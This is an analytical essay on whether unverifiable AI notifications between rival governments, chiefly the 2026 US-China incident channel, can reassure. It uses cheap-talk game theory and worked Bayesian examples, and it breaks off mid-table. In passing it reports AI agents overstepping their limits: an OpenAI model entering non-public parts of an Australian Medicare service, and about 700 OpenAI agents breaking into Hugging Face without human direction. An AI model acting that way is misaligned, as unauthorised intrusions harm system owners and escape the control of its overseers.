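# The reassurance value of AI notifications that rivals cannot check

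## What an uncheckable AI notice is, and where such notices are now proposed

Rival governments have long told each other about some of their own military activity, such as an upcoming missile test or an exercise near a border, so that the other side does not assume something worse. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for similar messages about artificial intelligence (AI). A government can watch for a missile test it has been told about, but if it is told that a foreign laboratory has paused its work or trained a model for some harmless purpose, it usually has only the other side's word.

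An *uncheckable notice* is a statement to a rival about an AI event that the rival cannot independently confirm when it receives the statement. The *sender* is the state or developer that gives the notice, and the *receiver* is the rival. A notice provides *reassurance* if it leads the receiver to think the sender is less likely to be a threat and to act differently as a result.

The receiver's "own means" include satellites, spies, intercepted messages and whatever the sender's engineers publish or accidentally reveal, so a notice that Washington or Beijing could check may be uncheckable for a smaller state. A notice counts as uncheckable if the receiver cannot check it on receipt, even if a defector or a leaked document reveals the truth years later. The chance that a false notice is ever found out is its *discovery probability*, which is separate from whether the notice is checkable.

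Some facts about AI are easy to see from outside. A large data centre covers many hectares, draws as much power as a town or city, and needs substations and rows of cooling units that show up in satellite photographs. Its owner must also buy tens of thousands of chips, and suppliers and shippers know about the orders. If a government declares such a site, a rival can look for it.

An algorithmic advance, meaning a better method for training or running a model, leaves almost no evidence of this kind. It may be a few pages of code that a dozen people understand, and the laboratory can test it on machines it already has. Fine-tuning, which further trains an existing model to give it a particular skill or disposition, is nearly as hard to spot. The computation needed for training grows roughly with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text, so for a given model it is roughly proportional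 to the amount of text. Suppose the original training occupied a cluster of chips for 90 days. Fine-tuning on one ten-thousandth as much text would occupy that cluster for about 13 minutes, or one hundredth of it for a little under 22 hours while the other chips continued to serve customers. Some later training requires much more computation, particularly reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. But it can run in the same buildings on the same power supply, so a photograph of the roof does not reveal what the chips are computing.

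Notices about accidents can sometimes be partly checked. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* describes an accident disclosed by OpenAI, in which one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. The service's operators can search their own logs for the intrusion, but they cannot search OpenAI's records to learn what the exercise was for. If the model had instead broken into a system inside OpenAI, outsiders would have had no logs to search.

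### Four kinds of notice

AI notices differ in what the sender gains from being believed, and that gain is the best first guide to how tempting it would be to lie.

A sender that *admits an accident*, such as its model getting loose in a rival's network, wants the rival to treat the event as a fault and not as an attack. The admission is embarrassing, so a sender with nothing to explain has little reason to invent one. But a government that had ordered the intrusion would also want to call it an accident. The receiver cares only about whether the intrusion was intended, and it may be unable to check that even when it is certain the intrusion happened.

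A sender that *reports an advance* is tempted to exaggerate, because investors, allies and opponents all then treat it as stronger. But a laboratory with a real lead may prefer to say nothing so as to keep that lead.

*Announcing a run* is closest to the old practice of warning of a missile launch. The sender tells the receiver that it is about to train or fine-tune a model, and for what purpose, hoping the receiver will not imagine something worse if its spies report the work. The stated purpose is usually the doubtful part. For example, fine-tuning a model to find software flaws so they can be repaired looks much the same as preparing to break into other people's systems.

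The last kind is *declaring a pause or denying an activity*, as in "we have stopped" or "we are conducting no such run". The sender benefits if the receiver relaxes, perhaps by slowing its own programme or taking fewer precautions, and a sender that means harm benefits most. A denial is also the hardest notice to support with evidence, because opening some laboratories to inspection doesn't show that there are no others.

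### The channel between Washington and Beijing

When Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. On 20 September, after talks in New York with the Chinese Vice-Premier, He Lifeng, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Bessent spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two countries. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said only that the two men had discussed AI issues. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert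 system to China*, wrote that the American side kept its chip export controls out of the proposal and that a day later Beijing had still not said whether it accepted.

The timing was awkward for a measure that depends on trust. Lim and Kok note that on 8 September three US agencies had accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that China had called the accusation groundless. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a human directing them. That break-in is a fair example of what the mechanism is for. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have wanted to know within hours whether Washington was behind it.

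Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that such a mechanism can start without strategic trust, as long as both sides acknowledge that they are vulnerable. He thought that named contacts, an agreed way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. His argument is persuasive about facts but less so about intentions, because an alert sent through even the best-organised channel contains only what the sender chooses to include.

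On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States had already held their first dialogue on AI as part of their economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The AI talks therefore began among the officials who negotiate tariffs. Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. In *Before the first AI crisis*, a comment for the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote that the summit closed without a formal AI agreement.

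Late that same night the White House published a fact sheet that contained one, and China followed on 26 September with a text of its own. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they do not quite match:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
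| Status of the talks | the two countries "established" them | the two sides agree on their establishment |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

The White House said that the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. But the Chinese text keeps to "AI", as does Xinhua's bulletin that day, *Urgent* (2026). If the American term is only a new label, the two versions of the channel have the same scope. If it means only the most advanced systems, as the words ordinarily suggest, then an accident with a less advanced model counts as an incident in Beijing's version but perhaps not in Washington's. Neither text makes clear which reading is right. The Chinese statement was one page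 long and gave little detail, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which also reports a separate plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries.

Bessent discussed the dialogue again on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, and he confirmed the agreement on a direct channel for serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports these remarks and his warning that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide". According to EconoTimes, he said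 the channel would let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. China's public summary did not list the topics Bessent put on the agenda.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington had announced tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant. The most definite result came from Bessent, who said on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that no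 major military operation should go ahead without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is a pledge about future conduct rather than a notice, but a rival would find it just as hard to check. Neither the Xinhua nor the AsiaOne report mentions the incident channel, or a separate session of the AI dialogue that both governments had promised for November. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

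### What the agreement leaves open

On 17 November, the eve of the Shenzhen gathering, EconoTimes could find no public statement of what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert. Berkowitz had raised much the same doubts in September. The lack of a defined threshold for reporting may matter most. Christopher LaRoche, whose essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* EconoTimes summarises, argues that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. If nobody has defined an incident, silence can also mean either that nothing happened or that the sender did not think an event was worth reporting.

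Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that the mechanism could serve as a confidence-building measure, an agreed practice meant to lower the risk of war by misunderstanding, but he doubted that the two sides would use it effectively. Earlier direct lines between them have a patchy record. Lim and Kok also note that the mechanism gives the private sector no role. Private developers run most of the leading laboratories in the United States, and a company learns of an accident in its laboratory before the government does. An alert to Beijing would therefore depend on what the company had told Washington and what Washington chose to pass on.

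The September texts provide for a channel for incidents, but the wording quoted from the two governments does not oblige anyone to use it. The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Officials could raise a new algorithm there, but the published terms do not require notice of an algorithmic advance, a fine-tuning run or a pause. Exchanging good practice on testing, as Bessent hopes to do, would not require such notice either, since a government can explain how it tests models without disclosing which ones it has. Only the admission of an accident therefore has an agreed route between the two governments, and it is also the notice in which they most plainly share an interest. A sender might still volunteer the other three kinds.

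### How far a notice should move belief

Suppose a government volunteers a notice telling its rival that it is not fine-tuning any model to attack power grids. What should the rival think?

Game theorists start from the sender's *type*, meaning what the sender privately is or intends. Two types are enough here. A benign sender develops AI for commerce, science and its own defence. A hostile sender wants a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that it could impose its will on rivals without serious risk. Real governments are more mixed, and they change, but the receiver's decision often depends on which type the sender more closely resembles.

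The denial about power grids is close to pure *cheap talk*, a message that the sender loses nothing by sending, that binds nobody and that cannot be verified. A *costly signal* is an act or statement that involves a loss for the sender. However large the loss, it informs the receiver only if one type of sender is more willing to accept it than the other. Shutting a large data centre for six months would be an example, because it forfeits revenue and time, and a sender racing for a decisive lead would mind the lost time far more than one that was not. Admitting an accident is somewhat like a costly signal, because it embarrasses the sender and shows a competitor where the sender's safeguards failed.

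When both types send the same message, they *pool*, and the receiver learns nothing from hearing it. When they send different messages, they *separate*, and the message gives the type away. Most cases lie between these extremes, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, measures how far between. In terms of odds it is short:

odds after the notice = odds before the notice × likelihood ratio

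The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more often one type of sender sends the notice than the other does. Suppose the receiver starts with a probability of 0.60 that the sender is benign, which gives odds of 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5. Suppose also that a benign sender would declare "no such run" 95% of the time and say nothing the other 5%, out of confusion or a general habit of secrecy. The likelihood ratio then depends on how often a hostile sender would make the same declaration.

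If a hostile sender would send the same notice 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06. The odds that the sender is benign rise from 1.5 to 1.58, and the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.61. If a hostile sender would send it only 30% of the time, the ratio is about 3.17, the odds rise to 4.75, and the probability rises to 0.83. The notice's wording and the benign sender's honesty are the same in both cases.

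Whether either result counts as reassurance depends on whether it would change what the receiver does. Suppose the receiver will slow its own programme only if it is at least 75% confident that the sender is benign. That requires odds of 3 to 1, twice its starting odds, so the likelihood ratio must be at least 2, and a hostile sender must be willing to make the declaration no more than 47.5% of the time. If a hostile sender would make it 90% of the time, the receiver will not slow its programme.

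On the same figures, the receiver should also update when it hears nothing. If a hostile sender would make the declaration only 30% of the time, silence should lower the receiver's estimate that the sender is benign from 0.60 to about 0.10. If a hostile sender would make it 90% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 0.43. Under Bayes' rule, the receiver's belief, averaged over everything it might hear or fail to hear, must equal its starting belief. A notice can therefore reassure a rival only if its absence would have been worrying.

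Nobody can look these percentages up, so the receiver has to estimate how often a hostile sender would give the same reassurance. It can base that estimate only on what such a sender would gain by giving it and lose if the truth came out.

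## The sceptics' case: a notice that cannot be checked tells a rival nothing

Sceptics argue that a hostile sender gains a great deal by calming its rival and, if nobody can check, loses nothing by lying. It will therefore always give the same reassurance as a benign sender. The likelihood ratio is then exactly 1, and the notice should not change the receiver's beliefs.

### Why both types send the same message

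Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain the logic with a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer thinks the two equally likely. It wants able people in a demanding job and everyone else in an undemanding one, but Sally wants the demanding job in either case because it pays better. She will claim high ability whatever the truth, so the employer learns nothing from the claim, or from anything else she could say. On Farrell and Rabin's figures, giving her the demanding job is worth 0.5 to the employer on average, against 1.5 for the undemanding one, so she gets the undemanding one. If her ability is high, both she and the employer lose by this.

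A government that declares "we are conducting no such run" is in Sally's position. Suppose, as before, that the receiver starts with a probability of 0.60 that the sender is benign and will slow its own programme if that probability reaches 0.75. If the receiver slowed because it believed the denial, a hostile sender would issue one too. Once both types issue the denial every time, hearing it leaves the probability at 0.60, and the receiver does not slow. Stronger wording would not help, because a hostile sender can copy any wording. Both types keep sending the notice because silence would look suspicious, so it becomes a formality.

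Game theorists call this outcome a *babbling equilibrium*. It is an equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. The receiver ignores the messages because they don't vary with the sender's type, and the sender has no reason to make them vary because the receiver ignores them.

An equilibrium in which the listener ignores the message exists in every game of cheap talk, even between close friends, so its existence proves little. Farrell and Rabin call it absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) gives formal reasons to expect players to reach an informative equilibrium in one class of games.

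The sceptic therefore needs the stronger result that no informative equilibrium exists. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, none exists when the two sides' interests are directly opposed or when the sender always wants the receiver to do the same thing. The denial fits the second case because both types of sender want the receiver to slow down. If two messages led to different responses, both types would send the one that got the response they preferred.

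A hostile sender may even be more eager than a benign one to send a reassuring notice. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, because it can then exploit its lead. Suppose a hostile sender issues a reassuring notice 90% of the time, and a benign one only 60% of the time because its security officials dislike disclosing anything. The likelihood ratio is 0.67, so a notice lowers the probability that the sender is benign from 0.60 to 0.50. A hostile sender that foresaw this would reduce its notices to the benign sender's rate, which would bring the ratio back to 1.

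### Private information and the incentive to misrepresent it

The best-known form of the argument in political science is in Fearon's (1995) *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which starts from the fact that fighting is expensive. In his example, two states dispute something worth $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both think their chances are even, war is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. But if each is certain that it would win, each values war at $80 and no split can satisfy both. Fearon asks why they don't avoid this by sharing what they know about their own strength.

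Fearon's answer is that states have private information and incentives to misrepresent it. He shows how this affects diplomacy with a simple model in which state A seizes some share of what is in dispute, and state B must either accept the loss or go to war. A does not know how much B wants to avoid a war. Before A acts, B can announce what it would fight for. If a tough announcement led A to take less, B would make one whether or not it meant it, so A learns nothing from it. Unless A chooses how much to take at random, it takes the same amount whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

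He finds the pattern in the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. This was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier. Meanwhile the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, was pretending to go along with British proposals for a mediation conference. The British foreign secretary, Grey, may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning to Germany until 29 July, when it had become harder for anyone to back down.

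The Germans did not believe a true threat. The British seem to have half believed a false reassurance, and a sceptic can fairly cite Grey's mistake as a reason to ignore reassurances. But the mistake also shows that real receivers do not always behave as the model predicts.

Fearon's other example, the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, is closer to a notice of an algorithmic advance. The Russians were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, and the Japanese had much better intelligence about both armies. Japan might have won concessions without a war by convincing Russia of its strength. But the Russians had no reason to believe a bare announcement, and a full explanation of how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. A laboratory with a new training method has much the same difficulty, because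 the surest way to prove the advance is to show the rival the method.

Besides private information, Fearon identifies a second main cause of war, the commitment problem, in which states understand each other perfectly but cannot rely on each other to keep a bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both ideas to the AI race and treats the commitment problem as the more dangerous. If that is right, even a true notice that the receiver believed would remove only part of the danger, because it would describe the sender's current intentions without binding the sender to them.

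### Why reassurance is harder than threat

State B in Fearon's model exaggerates its willingness to fight, whereas the sender of a reassuring notice plays down any conflict. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that this difference matters. In coercive bargaining, a state tries to convince a rival that it would fight for something they both want, while in reassurance it tries to convince the rival that their goals are compatible. Most scholars accept that states can make their threats more believable, but a prominent school holds that reassurance is effectively impossible. Yoder does not go that far, but he finds three obstacles to reassurance that mostly do not apply to threats.

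A rising state has an incentive to hide what it wants. While it is weak, open hostility would bring opposition from stronger states that can still hold it back, so it does best to cooperate now and press its demands later. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, whose good behaviour told American observers little because a hostile China would also have wanted to avoid containment while its economy grew. A rising state's threats are easier to believe than its reassurances, since a state that is willing to fight today will be more willing once it is stronger. A state whose laboratories are a few months from a large AI advance resembles a rising power on a very short timetable, and if it is hostile, it most wants its rivals to stay calm during those months.

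Another obstacle is that signalling peaceful intent usually leaves the sender more exposed. A state that sends troops to a border to show resolve also has them there if war comes, which partly offsets the burden of sending them. Yoder reviews the main peaceful signals scholars have proposed, including cutting forces, passing up easy expansion, accepting arms control on terms that favour the other side and buying only defensive weapons. He finds that each can make a peaceful state less secure against the receiver or third parties.

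The same is true of a six-month pause in AI development, which lets every other developer gain ground, including those that promised nothing. Many benign senders will therefore refuse to pause, so the receiver cannot treat a refusal as proof of hostility. It then has little evidence except notices that require little sacrifice, which both benign and hostile senders are willing to send.

Finally, the receiver may see what a state does without knowing why. Yoder recalls that Nazi Germany presented its aggression in the 1930s as the reunion of ethnic Germans, and that Soviet leaders just after the Second World War attributed their conduct in Eastern Europe to insecurity and temporary military need. In both cases the conduct was visible, but the stated motive was false. In coercive bargaining, by contrast, a state usually wants its rival to know what it cares about most, because it hopes for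 concessions there. Like the German and Soviet leaders, a hostile sender could admit to fine-tuning a model to find software flaws but call the run defensive.

Yoder concludes that reassurance is harder than threat, but he expressly rejects the view that it cannot work. He suggests, for example, that a hostile sender has less to gain by pretending if the receiver keeps up some limited containment whatever the sender says. He also notes that formal models regularly find that the greediest states do not hide their aims, because they would rather take what they want at once. That would help a receiver if the prize were already within reach. But a state cannot seize a decisive strategic advantage before its laboratories have produced one, so even a very greedy sender has reason to wait and to sound friendly in the meantime.

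### How notices could do harm

Some sceptics go further and think uncheckable notices are worse than useless. This does not follow from the babbling argument, because a notice cannot mislead a receiver who ignores it. Their claim holds only if a deceiver can exploit receivers who are sometimes credulous, as Grey may have been. Farrell and Rabin observe that real people lie less than game theory suggests they should, and also question each other's statements less.

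AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang under which states would deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. According to the commentary, a state under that threat would have good reason to spread false information that it was further behind than it was. This point is mainly about propaganda, but a false notice of a pause would serve the same purpose. A rival that relaxed as a result might not detect the advance until it was too late to respond.

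Notices also take up analysts' time, even if the analysts only establish that they can't confirm them. AI Frontiers counted at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models in August 2025, each with some of its work spread out, and doubted that intelligence services could follow them all. A sender could even use a true notice of a run at one site to draw attention away from another. This harm is easy to exaggerate, though, because an agency can file a notice and carry on with its work.

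A discovered lie does more lasting damage. If Beijing caught Washington in a false statement about a training run, it would have reason to doubt the next accident alert from the same officials, even if that alert were true and urgent. The two governments already have little trust in each other. *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation* (Siegel, 2026) describes how people in each country treat calls for AI safety as manipulation by the other. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the absence of similar "doomer" groups in China was a sign that the American campaign for a slowdown was manufactured. On 30 August 2026, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster argued that American efforts to restrain dangerous AI abroad would not seem sincere while American firms escaped real scrutiny at home.

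Two weeks later, China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering" when a reporter asked about the concerns of Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) adds that Beijing relies on strict government control of the technology and worries less than people in Silicon Valley about losing control of it. These are public arguments about policy, and officials may privately disagree with them. Still, people who suspect a plot behind a call for caution are unlikely to believe a rival's denial without checking it.

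### The relay problem

So far the sender has known the truth and chosen whether to tell it, but with AI a government may not know the truth. When Washington says that no such run is under way, it is largely repeating what private companies have told it. A government can therefore pass on a false statement in good faith, which is called the *relay problem*. The company may have concealed the run, misunderstood the question or lost track of what its systems were doing. Siegel points out that there is no agreed source of facts, fully independent of the companies, for checking their claims.

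Governments also make mistakes. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in a Chinese state newspaper, retells a CNN report about an incident in spring 2026. American forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot to combine several sources and then AI to write the report, and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review revealed the mistake. If Washington had sent Beijing a message about the cargo that morning, it would have believed the message, but the message would have been wrong.

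*Bayesian Bullshit* (2024), an economics paper, models a sender who may know nothing about the matter. This possibility adds noise to some messages but not to others, because there are things an uninformed sender never says. For AI notices, this suggests that ignorance will make denials less reliable than admissions. A government that knows little can easily say that all is well, but it is unlikely to describe a particular accident in detail.

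Honest error and deceit do more damage together than either does alone. Suppose the receiver wants to know whether a rival country is carrying out a certain dangerous training run, and starts with a probability of 0.60 that it is not. It will slow its own programme if that probability reaches 0.75. When there is no run, the rival government says so 95% of the time. When there is a run, two things can still produce the same notice:

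- The developer may have kept the run from its government. Suppose this happens in 40% of cases. The government then believes there is no run and says so 95% of the time, so honest error produces a false notice in 38% of all cases in which a run exists.
- The government may know about the run and lie. Suppose it does so in 40% of the cases it knows about. If it knows about only 60% of runs, lies produce a false notice in another 24% of cases.

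| What can make the notice false | How often the notice comes when there is a run | Likelihood ratio | Probability of no run, after the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error only | 38% | 2.5 | 0.79 |
| Lies only, by a government that knows of every run | 40% | 2.4 | 0.78 |
| Both | 62% | 1.5 | 0.70 |
| Both, with the government lying 90% of the time when it knows | 92% | 1.03 | 0.61 |

The receiver still slows its programme in response to the notice if there is only one source of falsehood, but not if there are both. If the government lies nearly every time it knows of a run, the notice is almost worthless.

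A receiver that later learns a notice was false may also misjudge the reason. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power. A receiver that thinks this way would probably take a company's mistake for a government's lie. In the third row of the table, honest error accounts for 38 of every 62 false notices, so a receiver that attributed every false notice to deceit would be wrong about three times in five.

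### What the argument depends on

The babbling argument is valid, but it needs three premises, and none of them holds for every AI notice.

The sceptics' case assumes that the sender risks nothing by lying. That is true only if the lie is almost certain to stay hidden or if exposure would do the sender no harm. A government that lied in public, or whose lie was known to dozens of engineers, could not count on either.

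It also assumes *no overlap of interest*, meaning that the sender wants the receiver to believe the same thing whatever the truth. This describes a denial between rivals fairly well. It is less true of accidents, because a government whose model has escaped may need the other side to find the model and shut it down. In Farrell and Rabin's second version of Sally's story, she is happier in whichever job suits her ability, so she has no reason to lie and the employer can ask her.

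Finally, it assumes *no future dealings*. Fearon says in a footnote that his result changes if the two sides will meet again often enough, in similar enough circumstances, to build reputations. Patell and Guest call private diplomatic assurances a standard example of cheap talk, but they too think that regular contact over a long period gives a rival some noisy evidence about intentions. Washington and Beijing have agreed to a dialogue on AI and also negotiate over trade, so each government will have chances to punish a lie, though a sender that expected a decisive lead within months might not care about later punishment.

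The relay problem does not depend on any of these premises. A government that never lied would still pass on its developers' mistakes, and it could reduce them only by learning more about what happens in its country's laboratories.

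## The case that plain words inform when interests overlap

A government whose AI model has escaped into networks abroad needs its rival's help to shut the model down, but it would probably prefer a milder response than the rival would choose, one that doesn't cut off half its internet traffic or put forces on alert. When two governments' interests partly overlap like this, a notice the rival can't check can be informative even from a sender that lies whenever lying benefits it.

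### Why a rough scale survives when a precise one fails

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of this situation. The sender learns a fact measured on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the severity of an accident, and sends a message. The receiver then chooses how strongly to respond. In the simplest version, every severity is equally likely, and the receiver wants a response equal to the severity. The sender wants a response that differs from the severity by a fixed amount *b*, the bias, which both sides know. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual response and the one it wanted.

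Suppose *b* is 0.05 and the sender prefers the weaker response. After an accident of severity 0.60, the receiver wants to respond at 0.60, but the sender wants a response of 0.55. If the receiver took exact figures at face value, the sender would report 0.55. The receiver would learn to add 0.05, the sender would then subtract 0.10, and the receiver would soon learn nothing from exact figures.

Farrell and Rabin point out that this reasoning assumes messages must be precise. If the receiver recognises only a few grades of accident, the sender can understate an accident only by dropping a whole grade, which may bring a weaker response than the sender wants.

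The cut-points between grades follow from this. A receiver that knows only that the severity lies in a certain range does best to respond at the middle of that range. At the boundary between two grades, the sender must be indifferent between the two responses, or it would move some accidents from one grade to the other. This makes each grade wider than the next more severe one by 4*b*, which is 0.2 here. Three grades then have widths of *w*, *w* + 0.2 and *w* + 0.4, which must add up to 1, so *w* is about 0.13. With four grades, the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2, which is longer than the scale, so there can be at most three grades.

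| Grade | Severities it covers | Receiver's response |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Serious | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Grave | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

For the accident of severity 0.60, the sender wants a response of 0.55. Reporting "serious" brings a response 0.15 stronger than it wants, but "mild" would bring one 0.28 weaker, so the sender tells the truth. The three grades reduce the receiver's average squared error by 81% compared with hearing nothing.

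With *N* grades, the extra widths add up to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must be less than 1. According to *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026), two grades therefore require a bias below 0.25, three a bias below 0.083 and four a bias below 0.042. At a bias of 0.20, "grave" covers only the worst tenth of accidents, and the receiver's average squared error falls by 27%. At 0.25 or more, the messages convey no information. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses the same limit to test the honesty of language models, since an adviser that conveys many more grades than the limit allows is more candid than self-interest would explain.

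These figures depend on the simple version of the model, but Crawford and Sobel show under much broader conditions that the sender in effect reports only which range the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies mistakes in the original proof and gives a correct one.

The mildest grade covers the widest range of severity, which is awkward for an alert channel. A report of a "mild" accident could mean anything from a trivial fault to one past the middle of the scale. "Grave" covers a much narrower range, and it is credible because a sender that likes to play accidents down would not use it lightly. An official ten-grade scale would not help, because at a bias of 0.05 the sender's reports would still convey only three levels.

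Crawford and Sobel also show that, under some further assumptions, before the sender knows what has happened, both sides prefer the arrangement with the most grades. Washington and Beijing therefore both have a reason to define their grades before the next accident, while neither has anything to play down.

However, parties whose interests overlap are not always candid. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally, the job applicant, knows which of two tasks needs doing. She would rather be hired for the right task than the wrong one, but once she says which it is, the employer no longer has to pay her a manager's salary to choose. Farrell and Rabin therefore expect her to keep quiet. A developer that badly wanted the other side to respond well might still keep quiet about an accident if a full account would reveal a valuable training method.

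### Shared vulnerability and trust

George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that the AI talks would gain substance only after the two sides had built mutual trust. Crawford and Sobel's model, which has no term for trust, fits better with Sun Chenghao's view that an alert system needs only an acknowledgement of shared vulnerability. In the model, how much a message can convey depends on the gap between the responses the two sides want, and a shared danger narrows that gap. If an escaped AI model is disabling hospitals in both countries, each government wants the other to respond at nearly full strength.

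But the receiver has to estimate the sender's bias, and distrust can inflate that estimate. Suppose Washington's true bias is 0.05, but Beijing suspects that the "accident" was an operation and puts the bias at 0.30. Beijing will then ignore even a candid alert. Sun's condition is therefore a little stronger than it sounds, because each side must also believe that the other is vulnerable.

Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A working line of communication would have saved time. But all the damage was on China's side, and Beijing most needed to know whether the bombing was deliberate, which Washington would have denied either way.

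### Admissions against interest

People tend to believe a statement that hurts the person who makes it. They are right to do so if a sender would rarely make the statement falsely. When the statement reports an accident, that depends heavily on timing.

Suppose a foreign model has entered a ministry's network unnoticed, and there is a 60% chance that the intrusion was accidental. A government whose model had escaped might report it 50% of the time. A government that had ordered the intrusion might report it as an accident only 10% of the time, because a report would expose the operation. A report is therefore five times as likely after an accident as after a deliberate intrusion, so receiving one raises the probability of an accident from 60% to 88%.

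If the ministry finds the intruder first and demands an explanation, a guilty government would call it an accident almost as often as an innocent one would. The same words would then barely raise the probability that it was an accident. An admission is therefore worth most in the hours before the receiver discovers the intruder, when a company may still be deciding what to tell its government.

A sender can also admit to one thing to hide another. A government with two escaped models might report the less dangerous one, hoping the investigation would stop there. Even if the report is true, the receiver can be wrong to feel reassured by it.

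Unwelcome statements about intentions can be informative too. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) models a crisis in which a threatened state can seek new allies, build arms or strike first, as well as give way or fight. In the model, cheap talk between adversaries can change what each thinks the other intends. A government that announces a large military AI training run invites such reactions, so it has little reason to announce one idly. A rival therefore has more reason to believe the announcement than a denial, which invites none of them.

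### Promises to hold back

Notices about pauses raise a different problem because they concern what the sender will do as well as what it knows. Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests for such a message. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is *self-committing* if the listener's belief gives the speaker a reason to carry it out.

In their example, Susan and Roberto want to eat together and can choose from several equally good restaurants. "I'm off to Eatery 2" passes both tests. Some messages in an AI emergency would also pass, such as "we will disconnect these servers at noon, so keep yours offline until then."

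A promise not to race is harder to make credible. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Farrell and Rabin's version gives each of two partners 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. A promise to work hard fails both tests, and even a partner who believed it would still slack. If AI rivalry has this structure, words cannot change the decision to race.

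In a *trust dilemma*, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does. The payoffs to a state might look like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
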